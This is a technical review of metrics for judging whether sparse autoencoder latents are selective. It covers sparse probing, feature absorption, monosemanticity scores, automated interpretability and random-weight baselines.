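Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adapted the method to SAEs by always using $k = 1$. They collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, fitted a separate logistic probe to every latent for each one, and recorded the lowest cross-entropy:

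$$\min_{i,w,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)+(1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(wz_i+b)\big)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the label, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$. The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which must be a mistake. Trying every latent avoids the problem with ranking them by mean differences, but the best of many thousands can score well by chance, as with sign counts.

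If $z_i$ is the activation of the latent in the worked example, the loss is 0.028, half the 0.056 loss of a probe that ignored the latent and gave every token a 1% probability. On a balanced test set, the latent's loss would be 0.30. *SPARC* (2025), which applies the same measure to image SAEs, notes that the reference point for a balanced set is 0.693, the loss from giving every example a probability of one half. Like F1, the loss can only be interpreted alongside the base rate.

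Gao and colleagues took $z_i$ before the step that sets most latents to zero, so a latent can have a low probe loss without ever firing. For example, its value could be −1 on every concept example and −3 on everything else. The measure therefore shows whether the latent's value before that step tracks the concept, but not whether its firing does. *SPARC* uses the values after that step, which is better for judging how well a latent detects the concept.

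On GPT-2 small, SAE latents had much lower losses than individual dimensions of the residual stream. For GPT-4 SAEs, the loss fell during training even though the SAEs had no access to labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the measure relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. For example, an SAE with separate latents for French nouns and French verbs would do poorly on a task about French, even if both latents were perfectly selective.

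*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests, made sparse probing a standard part of comparing SAEs. It reports results for $k$ of 1, 2 and 5 but focuses on 1, because a match between one concept and one latent is easiest for a person to interpret. The original *SAEBench* post (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, covering professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut to 128 tokens. The code averages each latent over all the tokens in a text before ranking the latents and fitting the probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines the reliability of the *SAEBench* tests.

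Averaging over tokens makes the test easier to pass. A latent for French verbs would be active somewhere in almost every French text, so its average could separate French texts from English ones almost perfectly, even though the latent would be inactive on most French tokens. High accuracy on SAEBench is therefore evidence that a latent is useful for sorting texts by topic or language, but weak evidence that it fires wherever the concept occurs.

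### The feature monosemanticity score

A one-latent probe also doesn't measure how much information the other latents carry about the concept. To account for this, *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) proposed the feature monosemanticity score, or FMS. It uses decision trees, which classify an example by checking in sequence whether particular latents are above certain thresholds. The first check uses the most informative latent, and the accuracy from that check alone is $\text{accs}_0$.

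They then remove that latent, train a new tree and record the accuracy of its first question. After they have removed the top $p$ latents in this way, the accuracy is $\text{accs}_p$. The local part of the score measures how much accuracy is lost:

$$\text{FMS}_{local}@p = 2\,(\text{accs}_0 - \text{accs}_p)$$

The global part measures how much accuracy the first tree gains as it grows to use more latents. If $\text{accs\_cum}_i$ is its accuracy at step $i$, and it takes $n$ steps to become almost perfect, then

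$$\text{FMS}_{global} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{accs\_cum}_i - \text{accs}_0)$$

The full score averages the two parts, multiplies the result by the accuracy of the best latent, and averages over all the concepts in a set $C$:

$$\text{FMS}@p = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\text{accs}_0^{c} \times \frac{\text{FMS}_{local}^{c}@p + \text{FMS}_{global}^{c}}{2}$$

On a balanced test set, the latent in the worked example has an accuracy of 0.89. If the next-best latent has an accuracy of 0.60 and the growing tree averages 0.95, the local part is 0.59, the global part is 0.94, and the score is 0.68. If the SAE also had an exact copy of the worked example's latent, the local part would be 0 and the score would fall to 0.42, although the original latent would still fire on the same tokens.

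This example shows that the FMS measures how concentrated a concept is in one latent, not whether the latent responds to only one concept. A latent that fired on both cats and cars could get a perfect score for cats if the dataset contained no cars and no other latent carried information about cats. "Monosemanticity" is therefore a misleading name for this measure.

The scale is also hard to read because useless latents do not score zero. If no latent is better than guessing on a balanced dataset, $\text{accs}_0$ is 0.5. The local part is 0, but the global part is 1 because adding more latents doesn't help. The score is therefore 0.25, close to what Härle and colleagues found for a standard SAE on Llama 3 8B. The table gives averages for toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information.

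| SAE | Accuracy of best latent | Global part | Local part, $p = 1$ | FMS@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Guided | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

The standard SAE's best latents were clearly better than guessing, but the score of 0.27 does not show this. The score's components are more informative. Removing the best latent lowered the standard SAE's accuracy by only about one percentage point, so other latents could replace it almost fully. The standard SAE needed 41 latents on average to match the accuracy of a single guided latent.

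The guided SAE has an advantage because Härle and colleagues reserved a latent for each concept and trained it with labels. The standard SAE was also unusually dense, with up to 2,048 of its 24,576 latents active at once. A sparser SAE might concentrate each concept in fewer latents, so these figures are better evidence that guided training works than that SAEs fail in general.

### Splitting and absorption

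One way a concept can be spread over several latents is feature splitting, where an SAE has several narrower latents in place of a broad one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for Gemma 2 2B in which one latent fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". Neither latent alone detects the letter well, but a sparse probe that uses both ($k = 2$) does much better. They counted a new latent as part of a split whenever adding it to the probe raised F1 by more than 0.03.

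Splitting is fairly harmless because both latents are easy to find and describe. Chanin and colleagues were more worried about a related problem, which they named feature absorption. They studied it with a spelling task because the correct answers are known. They prompted the model for the first letter of a word and compared SAE latents with a linear probe for each letter.

One latent appeared to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", even though the model could spell the word and the linear probe classified it correctly. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

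That second latent also carried the information about the first letter. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent was on other S words, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of its direction that matched the probe before ablating it.

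Absorption happens because SAE training rewards sparsity. Chanin and colleagues show this with synthetic data in which a general feature is present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. If each feature had its own latent, the two latents would fire an average of 0.30 times per input. Instead, the trained SAE learned one latent that fired only when the general feature was present without the specific one, and another that represented both features together. This lowered the average to 0.25 with equally good reconstruction.

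The first latent then has a purity of 100% for the general feature but a sensitivity of only 80%. A reader who saw only its top examples would find no errors and could not tell that it misses a fifth of the cases. Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting, so more training is unlikely to remove it.

Increasing $k$ does not reliably expose the problem either. Suppose a latent fires only on S words and catches 80% of them, giving it an F1 of 0.889, and "short" and its variants make up another 0.5% of S words. Adding the "short" latent to the probe raises the F1 to 0.892, a gain of 0.003, which is far below the 0.03 gain that counts as a split. If the missing fifth is divided among dozens of latents for particular words, none of them will raise the F1 by much.

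To measure absorption directly, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the linear probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents for the letter were active. They ablated the latents that were active on each word, and counted the word as absorbed if one latent had a much larger effect than the rest and its direction was at least slightly aligned with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. The true rate is probably higher, because their measure misses cases where several latents absorb the feature together or the main latent is still weakly active.

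SAEs with fewer active latents tended to have first-letter latents with higher purity and lower sensitivity. A latent's purity may therefore depend as much on how sparse the SAE was trained to be as on the model.

The original measure does not work in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has already moved the letter's information to another token, so ablation has little effect. Instead of using ablation, SAEBench measures how much of the probe's direction the suspected latent supplies. This works at any layer, but it does not show that the latent affects the model's answer.

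### SAE probes against ordinary probes

If latents correspond to real concepts, a probe that reads a few of them should do better when data are scarce or noisy, because it has fewer irrelevant directions to fit. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mostly with Gemma 2 9B. They used the four-step method with $k = 16$ and $k = 128$, reading the last token of each text. They compared it with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

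They imagined a researcher who picks whichever method has the best ROC AUC on validation data, and asked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the researcher's results on the test data. They did this instead of counting wins because someone who tries enough SAEs will eventually find one that does well on the test data. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result would have been slightly worse than without SAE probes.

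SAE probes did not help in harder conditions either. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and found no meaningful average improvement at any setting. They also flipped up to half of the training labels and compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe was no better.

An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. It used each latent's highest activation across all the tokens in a text, while Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When they tried the Anthropic approach on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used a single token. Once those probes could also combine information across tokens, using a learned weighting, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%, so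 most of the apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

Individual latents helped researchers find faults in datasets. One latent separated human writing from ChatGPT's with a ROC AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation, and the AI texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An ordinary probe led to the same discovery once the researchers looked at the tokens that activated it most. Another latent identified headlines from the Obama presidency with a ROC AUC of 0.78, though it seemed to respond to strings of numbers. A high score on a task is therefore weak grounds for naming a latent after that task.

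Labels chosen by people may not match the model's real features, so an SAE could score poorly even if it represents those features well. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using synthetic activations with known features. The best SAE design had an F1 of about 0.88, while ordinary probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The gap is expected because the probes were trained with labels and the SAE was not, but it shows that mismatched labels are not the only reason SAE latents classify worse than probes.

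These results are strong evidence against replacing probes with current SAEs when labels are available, but much weaker evidence about whether the latents are selective. A latent with a ROC AUC of 0.95 may be very selective and still perform worse than a probe at 0.97.

### Transfer to new data

A latent that represents a concept should still detect it when the examples change. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on eight datasets by translating the text, altering names or using harder examples. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. In one task, a latent was highly selective for the English words "living room" rather than the idea. It detected the phrase with a ROC AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, and it never fired on the French phrase itself.

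Irrelevant latents were a smaller problem. On two datasets, a language model ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the ROC AUC on the altered data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the change in data had lowered it.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) chose a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They used 2,000 questions about short passages to select latents from an SAE for the chat version of Gemma 2. On similar questions, the best latents were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. They then tested both on other kinds of questions.

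Neither the latents nor the linear probe was reliably better. Both did well on equations, where a question was unanswerable if it contained an undefined variable. The latents did badly on yes-or-no questions, but some did well on questions about celebrities, where the linear probe did badly. Combining several latents improved accuracy on the original kind of question but did not beat the best single latent on the new kinds.

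At an earlier layer, Heindrich and colleagues found good latents for several of the other question types when they searched on those types directly. Searching on the original questions had turned up different latents, so some of the failure came from the search. This is a serious problem in practice because someone who needs a latent to work on unfamiliar data cannot use that data to choose it.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) argues that we should expect both linear probes and SAEs to fail when familiar concepts occur in new combinations. If concept A appears only with B in training, a probe for A can succeed by tracking B, but it will then fail when A appears with C instead of B. Superposition makes this worse, because a boundary that is straight in the space of concepts can become curved when the model compresses the concepts into fewer dimensions.

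They tested this on synthetic data, leaving some combinations out of training. Their benchmark was a slower method that solves a separate optimisation problem for each input. Given the true concept directions, it was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, so the inputs still contained the information needed. SAEs had no consistent advantage over linear probes. Giving the slower method an SAE's learned directions barely helped, which suggests that the main problem was the directions, not the encoder. When the slower method had to learn its own directions, it did better than linear probes with up to 500 concepts (0.92 versus 0.83) but worse with many more.

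There is much less evidence from language models. On eight text-classification datasets with Gemma 2 2B, the slower method averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for an SAE. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that SAE codes never beat raw activations, but in their own results SAE codes did slightly better on news topics (94.62% versus 94.55%). More importantly, the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts, so the experiment doesn't test whether any of the methods works on new combinations. The researchers know of no public dataset of natural text that would test this.

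## Scores that need no concept labels

A sparse probe can test a latent only against labelled concepts, and most latents in a large SAE have no matching dataset. One alternative is to check whether the inputs that activate a latent resemble one another. Another is to have a language model describe the latent, then test whether the description predicts when it activates. Either method can score any latent, but the results depend heavily on the judging model. SAEs with random parts also often score almost as well as fully trained ones.

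### The MonoSemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the MonoSemanticity score, or MS, for image models. They pass a large collection of images through a separate model, the encoder, which turns each image into a vector. The similarity $s_{nm}$ of images $n$ and $m$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They also rescale the latent's activations to run from 0 to 1. If $\tilde a_n$ is the rescaled activation on image $n$, then

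$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m}$$

This is the average similarity of all pairs of images, with each pair weighted by how strongly both images activate the latent. Images that do not activate it have no weight.

For example, suppose a latent is active on only three images in the collection, two of parrots and one of a ruler, with rescaled activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. The parrots have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler. The weights of the three pairs are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, so

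$$\text{MS} = \frac{0.8\times0.8 + 0.5\times0.1 + 0.4\times0.1}{0.8+0.5+0.4} = \frac{0.73}{1.70} = 0.43$$

If the activation on the ruler were only 0.1, the score would rise to 0.67.

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of by their total weight. With 50,000 images, that would give the parrot latent a score below one billionth, and no sparse latent could reach the scores of 0.9 and above that Pach and colleagues report. The version above follows their released code, as described in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026).

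To compare MS with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 most activating images for each of two units and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs. The majority answer matched MS for 79% of pairs, and agreement rose from 56% when the two units' scores were within 0.1 of each other to more than 93% when they were at least 0.8 apart.

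This is good evidence that MS tracks how alike a unit's top images look. It is weaker evidence about selectivity, because the participants did not see images that activated the unit weakly. A selective latent can also have top images that look different from each other. For example, a latent for stripes might fire on zebras, shirts and pedestrian crossings, and its MS would be low if the encoder were more sensitive to objects than to patterns.

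### The encoder and the uniform level

The choice of encoder can change the score greatly. Pach and colleagues used two encoders to score the neurons in the last layer of a CLIP model and the latents of an SAE trained on that layer. With DINOv2, an earlier version of DINOv3, the neurons averaged 0.01 and the latents 0.23. With a smaller CLIP model as the encoder, the neurons averaged 0.48 and the latents 0.62.

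CLIP gives even unrelated images fairly similar vectors. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that two images from a 100-class dataset had an average similarity of 0.52 with CLIP, 0.33 with BLIP2, another vision-language model, and 0.07 with DINOv3. In the parrot example, the score would rise from 0.43 to 0.69 if the encoder gave the parrots a similarity of 0.9 and each parrot and the ruler a similarity of 0.5, even though the latent would be the same.

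A unit that is equally active on every image gives every pair the same weight, so its score is the average similarity of the whole collection. Benson and colleagues call this the uniform level. It is the natural zero point for MS, and one can correct a score by subtracting the uniform level and dividing by the largest possible gain, 1 minus the uniform level. If we use the original neurons' average to estimate the uniform level, the corrected scores for the SAE latents are 0.22 with DINOv2 and 0.27 with CLIP. Much of the disagreement between the encoders therefore comes from their different zero points. The two encoders also agreed with the participants' choices about equally often, which suggests that they rank units similarly.

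The uniform level also makes comparisons between neurons and latents misleading, because almost any dense unit would score close to it. Pach and colleagues take the original neurons' low scores, all very close to 0.0135 with DINOv2, as a sign that the neurons are polysemantic. Suppose, though, that a neuron has a rescaled activation of 1 on koalas, which make up 1% of the images, and 0.4 on everything else. A threshold of 0.5 would identify koalas perfectly. If koala images had a similarity of 0.9 to each other and all other pairs averaged 0.0135, the neuron would still score only 0.014, because pairs of koalas would carry less than a thousandth of the total weight.

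Sparsity has a large effect among SAEs too. When Pach and colleagues increased the number of active latents per image from 1 to 50, the average MS fell from 0.37 to 0.07, while the share of variance that the SAE explained rose from 31% to 75%. Latents that rarely fire can also get high scores by chance, since a latent that fires only on two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1. This may be why the best latent in each of Pach and colleagues' widest SAEs scored 1.00. Benson and colleagues exclude latents that are active on fewer than 20 samples to avoid this problem.

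MS needs only a measure of similarity, so it can be adapted to other kinds of data. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (Betti et al., 2026) applied it to models that represent places on Earth. In addition to the visual score, the paper used a geographic score in which the similarity of two places $d$ kilometres apart is $e^{-d/500}$. The geographic score measures whether a latent is active in one part of the world, not whether it responds to one concept. A latent that detected lakes on every continent would score close to the uniform level, while one that responded to everything in a single valley would score close to 1.

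### The Tversky score

Filus and Pokuciński avoid the outside encoder by comparing images according to the SAE latents they activate. They count a latent as active on an image if its activation is above its average on the training data. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of latents active on two images, the similarity of the images is

$$\text{TI} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cap B| + \alpha\,|A\setminus B| + \beta\,|B\setminus A|}$$

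The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed this kind of formula in 1977 as a model of how people judge similarity. Filus and Pokuciński set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1, so the formula becomes the number of latents active on both images divided by the number active on either. A latent's Tversky score is the average of this ratio over up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it.

For example, if two images each activate ten latents and share four of them, their similarity is 4/(4 + 6 + 6) = 0.25. The latent being scored is always one of those they share, so the similarity is never zero. The minimum is 1/19, or about 0.05, with ten active latents per image and about 0.008 with 64. Filus and Pokuciński found that TopK SAEs with ten active latents scored much higher than denser ones, but some of that difference comes from the formula.

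The larger concern is circularity, because the SAE provides both the latents and the standard for scoring them. If ten latents always fired together on the same set of unrelated images, and nothing else fired on those images, each of the ten would have a perfect score. A latent that fired only on dogs could score badly if the same SAE had separate latents for each breed, pose and background. Filus and Pokuciński recognise that latents can fire together for uninteresting reasons. They suggest also checking how much the original model's activations vary among the images that activate a latent, but this would again depend on a model's geometry, which the score was meant to avoid.

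Their main evidence for the score is that it agrees with MS. The correlation between the two was 0.77 to 0.92 across nine TopK SAEs trained on DINOv3, and 0.22 to 0.90 for SAEs trained on CLIP. However, these comparisons are less independent than they appear, because the encoder for MS was the model whose activations the SAE was trained to reconstruct. Images with similar activations tend to have similar SAE codes, so the scores would agree to some extent even if neither measured selectivity.

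A better test is whether the score predicts a separate measurement. Filus and Pokuciński trained a classifier on each SAE's latents, removed the latents with the largest weights for a class, and measured the drop in accuracy on that class. Across 18 SAEs trained on CLIP, the drop from removing four latents correlated at 0.86 with the average Tversky score and 0.65 with the average MS. For DINOv3 and BLIP2, MS predicted the drop better. The SAEs also differed in sparsity, and higher sparsity could both raise the scores and concentrate a class in fewer latents, so the correlations don't show that either score captures more than sparsity.

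### Automated interpretability

For language models, the usual method is automated interpretability. One model, the explainer, reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short description of what they share. A second model, the judge, is given only this description and new text, and predicts where the latent fires. OpenAI researchers introduced the original version in 2023. In it, the judge estimates the latent's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the real activations.

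This takes a lot of compute, so most researchers now use simpler tasks. In detection, the judge decides which passages contain a token that activates the latent. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the latent. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) prefer fuzzing in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* because earlier work found that it correlates with the original score.

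In 2024, before these tasks became standard, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used a related method on a few latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They proposed a description of each latent and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well it matched text on which the latent fired, from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 (cleanly identifies the activating words). They called this specificity, their term for purity, and found it was highest for strong activations. Because Claude rated only text on which the latent fired, the method could not detect examples of the concept that the latent missed.

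Detection has nearly the same weakness, even though it includes text on which the latent doesn't fire. Suppose the judge has a perfect description of the concept in the worked example, and sees 50 tokens on which the latent fires and 50 on which it doesn't. Only 40% of the latent's firings fall on the concept, so the judge classifies 20 of the first 50 tokens correctly. It classifies nearly all of the other 50 correctly, because the concept is rare among tokens on which the latent doesn't fire, and its overall accuracy is 0.70.

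A latent that fired on only 8 of the 100 concept tokens and on 12 others would also score 0.70. The concept tokens it missed would make up less than 1% of the tokens on which it did not fire, so the judge would rarely see one. A high score is therefore evidence of purity but not of sensitivity, which researchers can measure separately with generated text.

A low score is harder to interpret because the latent may be polysemantic, the explainer may have written a poor description, or the judge may have misapplied a good one.

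### Latents that carry most of the activation

Researchers usually report the average interpretability of a random sample of latents, with each latent counting equally. But SAEs use some latents far more than others. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured this with a latent's dominance, its share of the total activation on an input:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

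In SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten that fired most often typically provided 7.8% of the activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs. A misleading description of one of these latents would affect the interpretation of far more text than one of a rare latent.

Zhang and Wang's method, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), ranks latents by their average dominance, divides them into four equal groups and samples from each. The judge sees three passages, one each from the latent's low, medium and high activations, and has to put them in order. The score is the share of questions with a perfect order, so guessing would score about 17%. This avoids a problem with choosing test passages at random, which is that a rare latent may not fire on any of them, and a judge that always answers "no" will then be right whatever the description is.

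A test of the new task on 80 synthetic latents compared a correct description of each latent with one that swapped the medium and high activations. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80. A method in which the judge predicts activation strength on a fixed scale did so for 67, and methods in which it predicts only whether the latent fires did so for at most 22.

The main study covered more than 600 SAEs. The most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest, and the dominant quarter did worse in 65% of SAEs. The gap depended heavily on the SAE's design.

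| SAE design | Most dominant quarter | Second | Third | Least dominant quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.9% |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 64.6% |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5% | 60.8% | 61.9% | 62.1% |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 58.0% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Gated | 60.8% | 57.8% | 58.9% | 60.6% |

BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of inputs, had the largest gap. JumpReLU and Gated SAEs, which learn when each latent should switch on, had no significant gap. Zhang and Wang suggest this may be because the JumpReLU and Gated SAEs they used were less sparse.

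An unweighted average does not reflect the gap, but weighting latents by their activation would usually change the average only slightly. If the dominant quarter of latents in a BatchTopK SAE carried 80% of the activation, weighting would lower the average from 65.9% to 62.7%. With the overall figures, the average would drop by only about one percentage point.

The pattern seems solid. It persisted when Zhang and Wang allowed longer descriptions, compared latents that fired about equally often, and changed the explainer and the judge. They also found it in synthetic data with known concepts, where they could judge the latents without a language model. Their claim that the dominant latents contribute most to the model's computation is less well supported, since a large activation does not necessarily have a large effect on the output.

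Dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, a latent in the dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average latent. Scores for individual latents cannot measure this redundancy, because two copies of a perfectly selective latent would both score well.

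Latents can be redundant even if they rarely fire together. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired together on only 7 of the 366 tokens that activated either, but their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations raised the score of the test word "aim" by a similar amount. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. A description based on when these latents fire would miss how similar their effects on the model are.

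### SAEs trained on random transformers

A latent can be easy to describe without representing anything the model learned. To test how often this happens, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version had entirely random weights, another kept the trained word embeddings, and the third was the model before any training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so that even two occurrences of "the" had unrelated vectors.

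They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and judge. On the largest model, the fuzzing scores (ROC AUC) for trained and random weights overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random weights was clearer in small models, which is consistent with Bricken and colleagues' finding that interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

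The random models did well because they still give each token a consistent vector. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that fires only on the word "the", which is both selective and easy to describe. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread across tokens. In the random models, latents tended to respond to one token or a few. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the latents there represented more abstract concepts.

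The interpretability scores were therefore right about the individual latents, but they did not distinguish recognising a word from representing an idea. When Nalagatla and colleagues used random weights as a control for their sign counts, the trained models did clearly better. Their concepts grouped different words by meaning, which a network with random weights cannot have learned. The result from Heap and colleagues means that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs on trained models find more than simple features, though they do not claim that these SAEs find only simple ones.

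### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. In their main experiments they trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay at random values, and only the encoder learns.
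- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, so each latent can learn only its threshold for firing and its decoder direction.

In the automated interpretability test, the judge classified 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages for each latent. Its average accuracy was 0.88 for the soft-frozen SAE and 0.90 for the trained one. In one-latent probing on the SAEBench tasks, an SAE with a fully frozen decoder and the trained SAE both scored 0.70, while one with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. Choosing the best of so many latents can inflate all of these scores. The soft-frozen SAE matched the trained one on a test of editing facts in the model, such as which country a city is in.

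Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. That is fair, but the baselines are less random than their names suggest. A soft-frozen direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to an unrelated direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen latent can still learn a lot. Fully freezing the decoder hurt reconstruction much more. In one comparison, the trained SAE explained 85% of the variance, the soft-frozen one 79% and the frozen one 58%.

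A frozen decoder is also a weak null baseline for selectivity, because the encoder, which determines when a latent fires, can still learn. Freezing the encoder is a better test, and it did lower the interpretability scores. Only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. The results therefore show that latents can fire selectively without learned decoder directions, but not that random latents are as selective as trained ones.

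A synthetic experiment gives more direct evidence that SAEs can miss the real features. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on it. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

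### A frozen decoder on satellite data

Benson and colleagues used the same kind of baseline to measure how much of the MonoSemanticity (MS) score comes from training the dictionary. They studied two models, AlphaEarth and Tessera, that summarise a year of satellite observations of each 10-metre square of land as a vector. Their SAEs had 1,024 latents, with about 16 active per square. The table gives average scores for the visual and geographic versions of MS.

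| | AlphaEarth, visual | AlphaEarth, geographic | Tessera, visual | Tessera, geographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform level | 0.262 | 0.008 | 0.262 | 0.008 |
| Original dimensions | 0.265 | 0.009 | 0.263 | 0.009 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.437 | 0.102 | 0.392 | 0.063 |
| Trained, ReLU | 0.472 | 0.125 | 0.464 | 0.095 |
| Trained, BatchTopK | 0.465 | 0.140 | 0.460 | 0.097 |

Comparing the SAEs requires first subtracting the uniform level from each score. On AlphaEarth, the frozen decoder's visual score exceeded the uniform level by 0.175 and the trained BatchTopK SAE's by 0.203, so the frozen decoder achieved 86% of the trained gain. Across all the trained SAEs, this share was 83% to 87% on the visual score and 69% to 81% on the geographic score for AlphaEarth. It was lower for Tessera, at 64% to 66% on the visual score and 50% to 63% on the geographic score.

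Most of the improvement over the original dimensions therefore came from having a sparse code with a trained encoder. Learning the decoder directions also helped, since every trained SAE averaged higher than every frozen one on both scores. The highest score of any single latent distinguished trained from frozen SAEs less reliably, because the two groups' ranges sometimes overlapped.

Trained SAEs and SAEs with a frozen decoder scored almost the same on a test that used concept labels. Benson and colleagues compared each latent with 20 groups of concepts, such as water and cropland, and counted a match if the ROC AUC was at least 0.65 in either direction. On AlphaEarth, 88% of the latents in a trained SAE matched at most one group, as did 89% of those in an SAE with a frozen decoder, and most matched none. To reach 0.65, a latent that rarely fires elsewhere has to fire on about 30% of a concept's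 examples, and the average latent was active on only 1.6% of the land. A latent may therefore match few concepts only because it rarely fires.

Training made a much clearer difference to reconstruction. The trained BatchTopK SAE left 2.7% of AlphaEarth's variance unexplained, compared with 22% for the frozen decoder. A frozen-decoder latent for dry savanna was active mainly in the Sahel and missed similar land in southern Africa, South America and Australia. Its trained counterpart covered much more of that land. This wider coverage would lower the trained latent's geographic score, which is higher when activity is concentrated in a single region.

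## Removing latents and checking which concepts suffer

A unit can respond to only one concept and still have no effect on the model. Suppose two units each have an activation of 1 on texts about cats and 0 on everything else, and a neuron in a later layer switches on when their sum exceeds 0.5. Both units are perfectly selective, but removing either one leaves the neuron on for cat texts because the sum is still 1. Removing both switches it off. Another unit could be just as selective and have no effect because no later layer uses its output.

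Researchers look for such cases with ablation tests, in which they remove a unit and measure the damage. To ablate a neuron, they usually set its activation to zero. To ablate an SAE latent, they subtract its contribution $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$ from the activations $h$.

### Selective neurons in image classifiers

The best-known early result is negative. Morcos and colleagues ablated units in three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They then compared each unit's class selectivity index with how much ablating the unit raised the network's loss on test images.

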